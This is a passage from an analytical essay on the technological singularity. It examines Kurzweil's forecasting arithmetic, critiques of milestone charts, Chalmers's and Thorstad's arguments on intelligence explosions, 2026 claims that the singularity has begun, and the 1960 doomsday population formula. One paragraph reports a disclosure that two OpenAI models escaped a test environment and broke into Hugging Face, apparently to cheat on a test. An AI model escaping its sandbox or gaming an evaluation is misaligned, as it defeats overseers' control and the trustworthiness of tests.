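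That result suggests a problem with the unit. Kurzweil tied the rate of progress to how quickly people adopt new paradigms. The telephone took about half a century to come into significant use, and the mobile phone took about a decade. If adoption time halves every ten years, an invention that takes ten years to spread in 2000 will take three and a half days in 2100. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil's reasoning literally and finds that it "quickly veers into the absurd".

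Kurzweil answers that unenhanced people couldn't keep up with such a pace, but that machines, and people merged with machines, could. This meets the objection only if superhuman intelligence has already arrived. The projected 20,000 years of progress therefore can't be evidence that it will arrive, because the later and much larger part of that total depends on it. For the thirty years to 2030, before the doubling has its greatest effects, the smooth version gives a far less startling figure of about a century of progress.

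### From brain estimates to 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level machines combines a calculation about hardware with a forecast about software. To estimate the brain's computing power, he started with the computing needed to imitate parts of it and scaled up to the whole. Moravec, for example, had estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so by this estimate, imitating the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

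A second estimate came from software that locates sounds. It used 10^11 calculations a second to do the work of about a thousandth of the brain, which again gives 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, gave 10^15. Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 for his forecasts. He thought copying a particular person's mind might take 10^19, because the copy would have to reproduce the details of each neuron.

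Kurzweil's main projection was that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2025. He moved this to about 2020 because he expected specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet to make computing even cheaper. A strength of arguing from exponential growth is that, provided the growth continues, the date depends little on the exact estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Kurzweil calculated that a thousandfold underestimate would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and a millionfold one by about fifteen.

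He allowed about another decade for the software. He observed that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and expected blood-cell-sized robots to scan the brain from inside its capillaries during the 2020s. Researchers would then work out how each region operates and, by the mid-2020s, write programs that did the same. By the end of the decade, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a machine.

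Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression. This is a good reason to think that people can discover the design. But an adult's abilities also depend on years of learning, which isn't in the genome, and seeing neurons in more detail doesn't explain how they produce thought. Researchers therefore can't use the trend in scanning to predict when the software will be ready, the way they can use the price of computing to predict when the hardware will be.

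In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil described the plan to copy the brain as "along the lines of an existence proof" and said there were other sources of intelligent algorithms. That qualification was wise, because engineers have since built capable AI without first working out how each region of the brain works.

### Why 2045

Kurzweil dated the singularity by comparing the computing power people buy in a year with that of all human brains. He assumed ten billion people at 10^16 calculations a second each, for a total of 10^26 calculations a second. He expected annual spending on computing to reach a trillion dollars by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy at least 10^17 calculations a second, so the machines bought in a year would match the computing power of all human brains.

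Kurzweil reserved the term "singularity" for a profound expansion of intelligence. He predicted that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, and the machines built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He therefore set the date at 2045.

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. For these to happen between 2032 and 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every five months. If it doubled once a year, the rate Kurzweil reported for 2005, they would take until 2062. Starting from 10^20, his more generous figure for the early 2030s, would require twenty doublings, which would take until 2052 at one a year.

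The formula in Kurzweil's appendix, a double exponential fitted to twentieth-century machines, reaches 10^26 in 2049, four years later than in the main text. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10^24, which would make that year's machines 24 million times as powerful as all human brains. Four years is a small gap for a forecast made forty years ahead, but it shows that 2045 is a rounded choice even on Kurzweil's assumptions.

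The threshold is also a choice. The table applies his formula to other multiples of human capacity, holding annual spending at a trillion dollars.

| New computing in one year, compared with all human brains | $1,000 must buy (calculations a second) | Year from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10^17 | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10^20 | 2034 |
| A million times | 10^23 | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10^26 | 2049 |
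| A trillion times | 10^29 | 2055 |

The curve rises smoothly through all of these years. Kurzweil agreed that growth rates would remain finite, but wrote that they would look nearly vertical to people without enhanced minds. He set his date at the point where he judged the difference would be large enough to transform human life. Someone who chose a threshold of a thousand times, or a trillion, could use the same formula and get a date about ten years earlier or later.

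Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 also contains no term for software. A billionfold advantage in calculations becomes a billionfold advantage in intelligence only if the software makes equally good use of every calculation. Kurzweil himself estimated that the atoms in an ordinary one-kilogram rock change state often enough to perform 10^42 calculations a second, but he pointed out that the rock does no useful work because its atoms are not usefully organised. The same is true of a warehouse of computers without the right programs.

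### The countdown chart

Kurzweil charted the history of life and technology as well as that of computers. For each milestone in his "Countdown to Singularity", he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. About two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, while only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the number of years by ten, the points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present.

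The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked milestones that lead to human beings. The ancestors of cows passed through many of the same stages, and someone who cared about cows could replace the human milestones with later divisions of the cow family. Kurzweil argued that the trend did not depend on his selection. He plotted fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that they formed a thicker line along the same trend.

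The fifteen lists are evidence against the charge that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but they don't resolve Myers's objection, because humans compiled all of them and several deal only with human evolution. The lists are also not fully independent, since two bear the name of the physicist Theodore Modis, who also supplied exact dates for some of the others. Modis grouped 203 events from thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which removes random disagreement between the compilers but not biases they share, such as knowing more about recent events than about distant ones.

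An invented example shows how large the effect of such a bias can be. Suppose one notable event has happened in a village every year for 10,000 years, so the pace of events has not sped up. The village historian knows far more about recent events than old ones, and lists these ten.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First well | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
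| Great flood | 4,000 | 2,500 | 63% |
| Stone bridge | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| Water mill | 600 | 350 | 58% |
| School | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Railway station | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Clinic | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Sports hall | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Bus shelter | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Café | 2 | – | – |

On logarithmic axes the nine gaps form an almost perfect straight line, because each is about 60 per cent of the age of the milestone that begins it. The axes also make a close fit more likely. A gap between two past events can never be longer than the time from the first event to now, so no point can lie far above the line. And on a chart that covers nine powers of ten, a twofold error moves a point by only about 3 per cent of the height.

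The chart's slope shows that the listed events are denser towards the present. If the historian had listed one event every thousand years, all the gaps would be equal and the line would be flat. The slope can't show whether history sped up or the record got better. Technology almost certainly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, but the straightness of the line adds little evidence for this.

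### A singularity that is always now

Kevin Drum, a political blogger, noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he extended it to the present and found that major inventions should now be arriving about once a week, which would mean the singularity was already imminent, forty years early. The village chart has the same problem. If gaps are always 60 per cent of an event's age, the village should have had a milestone a month ago, another eighteen days later, and then more at ever shorter intervals up to the present.

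In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that any chart of this kind puts the singularity at the date it is drawn, because its horizontal axis measures time back from that date. If Benjamin Franklin had made the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He replied that one can extend a straight line only if the time axis is an ordinary one and new paradigms are available to continue the trend. He added that the milestone charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. He is right, but this means that the chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" supports no date, and the forecast has to rest on the price of computing.

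Kelly argued that even on an ordinary time axis, an exponential looks nearly vertical wherever the graph ends. Kurzweil had written that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where slow growth turns explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both objected that an exponential has no knee. If a quantity doubles every year and the graph covers ten years, the curve seems to bend upwards at about year 7, when it is at an eighth of its final height. If the graph covers twenty years, the bend seems to come at about year 17, and the curve looks almost flat at year 7.

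Kurzweil accepted that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but said that its effects differ along the way. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, it mattered to a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, growth at the same rate, from 10 million computers to 80 million, changed the world. Like Vinge, he compared the singularity to a black hole, but he said that he meant the event horizon and nothing infinite.

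This is Kurzweil's best reply, because it relies on a comparison with something outside the curve rather than on the curve's shape. The number of computers mattered once it was large compared with the number of people. But the date then depends on choosing the right comparison, which can't be determined from the steepness of the curve.

Kurzweil's own illustration of exponential growth is a lake in which lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of the water when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The last few doublings matter more than the earlier ones because the lake is limited in size, and that limit also ends the growth once the pads cover the water.

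## Three meanings of "singularity", and the claims of 2026 that it has begun

Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed about dates and also meant different things by "singularity". Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI and its dangers, identified three schools of thought that use the word. Kurzweil's school expects accelerating change, Vinge's expects a horizon past which prediction fails, and Good's expects an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky attributed a core claim and a bolder one to each school, and he argued that the core claims support one another while the bolder ones conflict.

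The distinction became more important in 2026, when the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. Some of their claims are plausible under one meaning of the word but false under another.

### Core claims and bolder claims

The core claim about accelerating change is that technological advances speed up later ones, so people who expect the future to resemble their own lifetimes will underestimate how much will change. The bolder claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of future inventions. A historian could accept that the twentieth century changed faster than the sixteenth without believing that anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

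Vinge's main claim is that people have done all the inventing so far, and that minds more intelligent than theirs will make a future stranger than most science fiction. The bolder claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone equally intelligent could know what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did. But a beginner who couldn't predict a single move could still predict that Deep Blue would win, so the results of a superhuman mind's actions might be quite predictable even if its methods were incomprehensible.

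The core claim about an intelligence explosion is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The bolder claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement leads to more than one other on average. Starting from 1,000 improvements, an average of 1.1 gives about 117,000 in the fiftieth round, while an average of 0.9 gives about five.

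The bolder version of Vinge's claim is that nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do. Kurzweil contradicts it whenever he describes the world after 2045. He estimates what computing will cost in the 2040s, explains how people will merge with machines and predicts that their intelligence will spread into the universe.

Kurzweil's view also conflicts with Good's. Kurzweil fitted his curve to a century in which human engineers designed the computers. Once machines do the designing, at the speed of transistors, progress need not stay on that curve. Yudkowsky made this objection to anyone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past human-level AI to make predictions about 2099. Predicting that an explosion will continue to the limits of physics also means predicting the behaviour of superhuman minds, which is impossible if Vinge's bolder claim is true.

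### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

Good stated his argument in a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided it into steps that a reader can accept or reject separately. Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

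1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so the argument does not support a date such as 2045. Each step also assumes that there are no "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A successful worldwide ban would therefore stop the explosion without refuting the argument.

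Chalmers offered two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. But he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

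The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people build AI by a method they can extend. Chalmers observed that human reproduction is not such a method, because it makes human-level intelligence but better sex does not make more intelligent babies. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more exact simulation would not be cleverer than the brain itself. Learning programs can be extended, because engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Today's AI comes from such programs, which makes the step more convincing than it was in 2010. Whether any existing machine counts as AI+ depends on how one weighs its abilities. The best models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, but they still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

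The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good, but Chalmers specified that each machine must improve on the last by at least as much as the first improved on its human designers. Such improvement relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. He acknowledged that the thesis might fail, for example if a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this case with two others, starting from a human level of 1 and counting a hundredfold increase as superintelligence.

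| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.3 | 1.6 | about 6 × 10^19 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (halving) | 1.2 | 1.2 | never |

In the middle row, intelligence rises forever but never reaches a useful level. An explosion therefore requires both endless improvement and gains that do not shrink too quickly.

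Chalmers described a "speed explosion", in which each machine also thinks twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers agreed that physics would stop the process before it reached infinity. After three years and nine months there have been only four generations, and intelligence is up by 46 per cent. All the later generations fall in the last three months, and the forty-ninth takes about a fifth of a microsecond. If each generation took six months instead, forty-nine would take more than twenty-four years.

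Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that anyone can multiply by 1.1. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only some ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and whatever people care about. This reply helps the argument but narrows its conclusion. He found the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

### Do gains keep producing gains?

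In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, granted that machines might approach human intelligence but disputed that sustained, accelerating growth would follow. He called that claim extraordinary, asked for equally strong evidence, and gave four reasons to expect growth to slow.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip makers' research fell eighteenfold, and they kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. Thorstad argued that the difficulty lies in the problem, so it would remain if machines did the research.

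Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical constraints matter too, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and factories and power plants take time to build.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent.

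Thorstad also attacked Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He added that Chalmers had confused intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. These objections are convincing, because one example can't show that the same thing will happen forty-nine times in a row.

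The general case against growth is weaker, because Chalmers allowed the proportionality thesis to apply only to certain kinds of machine and a limited number of generations, as long as these were enough to reach superintelligence.

Moore's law also fits Thorstad's argument poorly, because the number of transistors kept doubling while research productivity fell. More researchers made up for the harder problems, and companies can copy an AI that does research far more quickly than they can train a human researcher. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a related argument by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that growth can still reinforce itself if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

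In the earlier equation for knowledge that helps to produce more knowledge, dW/dt = W^p, growth is slow when p is ½. If better knowledge also makes AI researchers cheaper, so that their number rises in proportion to W, and progress is proportional to their number, the rate becomes W × W^½, or W^1.5. Starting from 1, knowledge then reaches infinity after two units of time, even though ideas still get harder for each researcher to find.

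That calculation assumes an unlimited supply of chips for the new researchers to run on, so Thorstad's bottlenecks become the more serious objection. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. If better software is not enough for an explosion, adding better chips might be, and if that also falls short, adding more chip factories might be. But building a factory takes much longer than training a model. On this view, a bottleneck might stretch an explosion from months to many years without preventing it.

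The comparison with chess ratings depends on the unit of measurement. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that changing the scale in this way can make his argument succeed or fail. Neither he nor Thorstad had a measure of intelligence that could settle the question.

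Thorstad argued that defenders of an intelligence explosion had not met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible, and he was right about the defences he examined. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) listed recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, along with three other routes from human-level machines to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents. Genewein works at Google DeepMind, which is pursuing superintelligence.

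### Claims that rest on faster change

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He was describing accelerating change. He reported that scientists said AI had made them two or three times more productive, and he expected that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", so he did not think a full intelligence explosion was under way.

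Altman also wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". That is true of any exponential, so it can't be used to identify when a takeoff started. His near-term predictions are easier to check. He thought systems that could "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. He said robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. His account would look wrong if AI tools stopped making research faster, or if scientists felt more productive but made no more discoveries.

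Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made the most modest claim of 2026. In February they wondered whether they were living through "the first quarter of the singularity", according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026). By August they had decided that it had begun. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) made public a letter to investors in which Stripe (2026) called the word "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" but dated the singularity's start to 1 January. The founders distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and said they had simply seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies.

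Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the number of companies incorporated through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent in a year. The typical business that joined in 2026 earned 50 per cent more than the typical business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage.

These numbers make the Collisons' claim plausible in the core sense of accelerating change, though only for one part of the economy. Some of the growth may come from Stripe taking customers from competitors. Kahn also cited an analysis of census data in which one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had hardly changed. If many of the new firms soon close, or the rate of formation falls back, the Collisons will have mistaken a boom for a turning point. Even a permanent jump would be acceleration only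 if the rate kept rising. But the Collisons wrote that they had "decided" to operate on this basis, and a company can sensibly prepare for a change it isn't sure has happened.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In the text, which he printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said the year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. He described it as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, which is the accelerating-change meaning. He also brought in the other two meanings by quoting Vinge's 1993 essay on machines that create still more intelligent machines, and on the point "where our models must be discarded".

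Clark's evidence does not support the three meanings equally. He cited AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These are good examples of faster work at the frontier of science, as is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This is relevant to an intelligence explosion, but code is an input to research, and ten times as much of it need not mean ten times the progress. His use of Vinge's horizon is the least convincing, because he went on to tell economists what to expect and how to prepare, which people can do only while their models still work.

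He did suggest a fair test of his main claim. He said that for half a century most countries had employed more and more researchers whose productivity kept falling, and he believed AI was changing this. If research productivity is still falling several years from now, the claim will have failed.

### "In the singularity"

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". As LaPresse (2026) reported, he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and based the claim on exponential improvements in algorithms, chips and data. Those improvements fit the core claim about accelerating change, but they had been going on for decades, so they don't explain why the singularity would have begun in 2026 rather than 1996.

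Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole because an onlooker can't see past the horizon, whereas Musk did so because a traveller can't get back out. None of the three meanings includes irreversibility, and a war or a strict international ban could still prove Musk wrong about that.

Musk went on to cite very different events as signs of the singularity. A few weeks later he called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. In the summer his reason was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". According to srmanuel's forum post *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), he welcomed it again in November because of a reported safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. A claim that can be supported by such different events is hard to disprove. Musk has been more specific about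 artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Electrek (2026) noted that he had predicted it for 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

In July, Altman also said the singularity had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on another podcast, adding that he had been waiting for it all his life and thought it would be "hugely positive". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. In the quoted remarks, Altman described a feeling that a long-awaited moment had come, but gave no measurement.

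Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the industry analyst Brian Jackson said this did not prove Altman's point, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson thought that in a real singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. His criteria are stricter than Good's, since a machine that designed a better machine on its owner's instructions could still start an intelligence explosion.

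Even by Good's standard, the July claim was premature. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers that train the best models. Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, which also suggests the claim was premature. Altman's statement is easiest to defend if he meant, as he had in 2025, that AI was making research faster and already contributing to its own improvement. Clear evidence that AI-written code and experiments had failed to improve the next models would count against that claim.

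### The foothills and the eve

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase leaves open whether the singularity has begun, but his other statements put the main event in the future. He expected AGI, which does not yet exist, to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with a century of change in a decade. This is a claim about accelerating change, with AGI as its cause.

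In June, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, but by October he had shortened this to two to three, as the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Part of his reason was the progress of his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, although it had not begun its first human trial by October. His forecast will have failed if no AGI exists by late 2029. More importantly, it will also have failed if AGI arrives and the following decade looks much like the last one.

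In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that the world was "on the eve of the singularity", less than five months after saying that it was in one. The statements contradict each other unless he changed what he meant by the word. In July he could have meant accelerating change, while in December he talked about "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, as a button nobody had yet pressed. The journalist Tom Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman was not very confident that people could press it without something going wrong.

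Altman also came close to Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which people can't foresee the future. He said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people would be able to do, or how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far AI could outstrip people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would bring this loss of foresight, and that competition made such intelligence inevitable if it was possible at all. Altman treated the horizon as a point where people could choose to stop. But he also predicted nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold, so he evidently thought some developments beyond it were foreseeable.

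Altman's evidence in December was the recent pace of AI progress, including start-ups in which two or three founders direct many AI agents. This supports the view that AI is changing work quickly, but it is weak evidence of how close full self-improvement is. He gave no deadline, so one disappointing year could not refute him. But if AI companies removed the remaining human steps from their research and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against an approaching intelligence explosion.

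None of these declarations meets Kurzweil's definition, in which people merge with their machines in about 2045 and so multiply human intelligence. Altman came closest to discussing such a merger in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably decide to "plug in" to computers through their brains. He placed that in the 2030s and said it might follow a major discovery in materials science.

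## Is technological change accelerating?

Most 2026 announcements that the singularity had begun relied on the claim that change was speeding up. Whether change is speeding up depends on what one measures, and a trend that has sped up for centuries can still stop. A formula from 1960, for example, reached infinity on a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, covering nearly two thousand years, and fitted this curve to them:

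N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula divides by zero in the middle of November 2026.

Animals in a limited space compete with one another, so a larger population usually grows more slowly, and the result is an S-curve. The three authors chose a hyperbola for humans because people can communicate. They suggested that a large human population acts like a single team playing against nature, and that each additional person makes the team better at it. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population, and found that the two were almost exactly proportional in the data. Absolute growth is then proportional to the square of the population, as in the hyperbola 1/(20 − t).

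The curve missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30. For decades afterwards, population seemed to be ahead of the formula's predictions. Stuart Umpleby, who collected the papers in the debate, published one in 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date.

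| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

To match the formula, population would have had to grow by 3.7 per cent a year by 2000 and by 14 per cent a year by 2020. The highest national birth rates have been only about five births a year for every hundred people, so from about 2007 the world could not have matched the formula even if nobody had died. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

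*End of the world in 2026?*, an article that compares the formula with later data, attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a resource limit. Finite resources mean that hyperbolic growth must end, but they don't explain why it ended when it did. Growth slowed while food per person was increasing. Families had fewer children as incomes rose and schooling and contraception spread, which is roughly what the 1960 paper had called for. It proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which it said would have to cut the average family to just over two children.

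According to the article, a doomsday in about 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the data reasonably well, so they never fixed the date as firmly as the title implied.

The failure matters for the singularity because many arguments about AI rely on a loop like the one from 1960, in which more people had more ideas and better technology supported more people. That loop broke when greater wealth did not lead to more children. A company that can spend its income on AI systems that do research may be able to restore that link, since the number of such systems doesn't depend on birth rates. But another link could break instead, and a good fit to two thousand years of data would not show that in advance.

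### Three things to measure

The arguments for a singularity depend on the percentage rate of growth rising, at least for a while. Steady exponential growth, such as an economy expanding by 2 per cent every year, is not enough.

The answer also depends on what is growing. Cheaper computing may help researchers make discoveries, those discoveries may become technology, and the technology may raise economic output. Each can speed up without the next doing so, and most disputes about acceleration come from treating evidence about one as evidence about the others.

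Computing power has grown fastest, but growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys has not kept accelerating. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Engineers train most AI on these chips. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In 2005, Kurzweil had reported a doubling time of about one year and expected it to shrink. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different machines, but the later doubling time is longer, and a double exponential would have made it shorter.

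The computing that goes into the largest AI models has grown much faster than this. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had increased four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Such spending can produce years of very rapid progress, but it can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

### S-curves and lists of inventions

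Theodore Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used in his countdown chart, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he assumed that his 28 milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. On these assumptions, a milestone followed by half as long a gap must have added twice as much complexity. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. The exponential implied that milestones would keep arriving at shorter intervals, but he preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon fall.

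Twenty years later, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he compared the curves with what had happened. According to the exponential curve, five more milestones should have occurred by then, but he found none. His logistic curve placed the next two around 2033 and 2078.

The missing milestones are good evidence against extending the chart, though Kurzweil had already said it supported no date. They are weaker evidence that change has slowed, because Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. Gene editing, smartphones and large language models appeared in those twenty years, and someone compiling a list in 2100 might include one of them. Modis's logistic has the same weakness as the exponential. The early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to its ceiling, and anyone who fits one already assumes that growth will level off. The AI results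 of 2026 are a serious candidate for a milestone about seven years ahead of Modis's schedule. One early milestone would not refute such a loose fit, but several more before 2033 would.

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used a much longer list of about 7,200 events from a history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873, and by 2005 it had fallen to seven important developments a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600. Huebner also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915. He calculated that if the decline continued, innovation would return to the level of the Dark Ages in 2024.

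Huebner measures how inventive the average person is, but people living through change experience the total number of developments. At seven developments per billion people a year, the total was about four a year in 1600, when some 550 million people were alive, and about 45 a year in 2005. So even on his figures, change was more than ten times as fast in 2005 as in 1600. His choice of book also matters, because historians need time to recognise which recent inventions are important, which lowers the count for the latest decades.

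Huebner's forecast of a new Dark Ages in 2024 has failed by any ordinary standard. That year, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to researchers at Google DeepMind for an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Americans also received more patents per person in 2019 than in 1915, although patent law and company strategy affect that number as much as inventiveness does. Huebner may still have been right that each invention takes more people than it used to, but a count from one book is weak evidence for that.

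### The complexity brake

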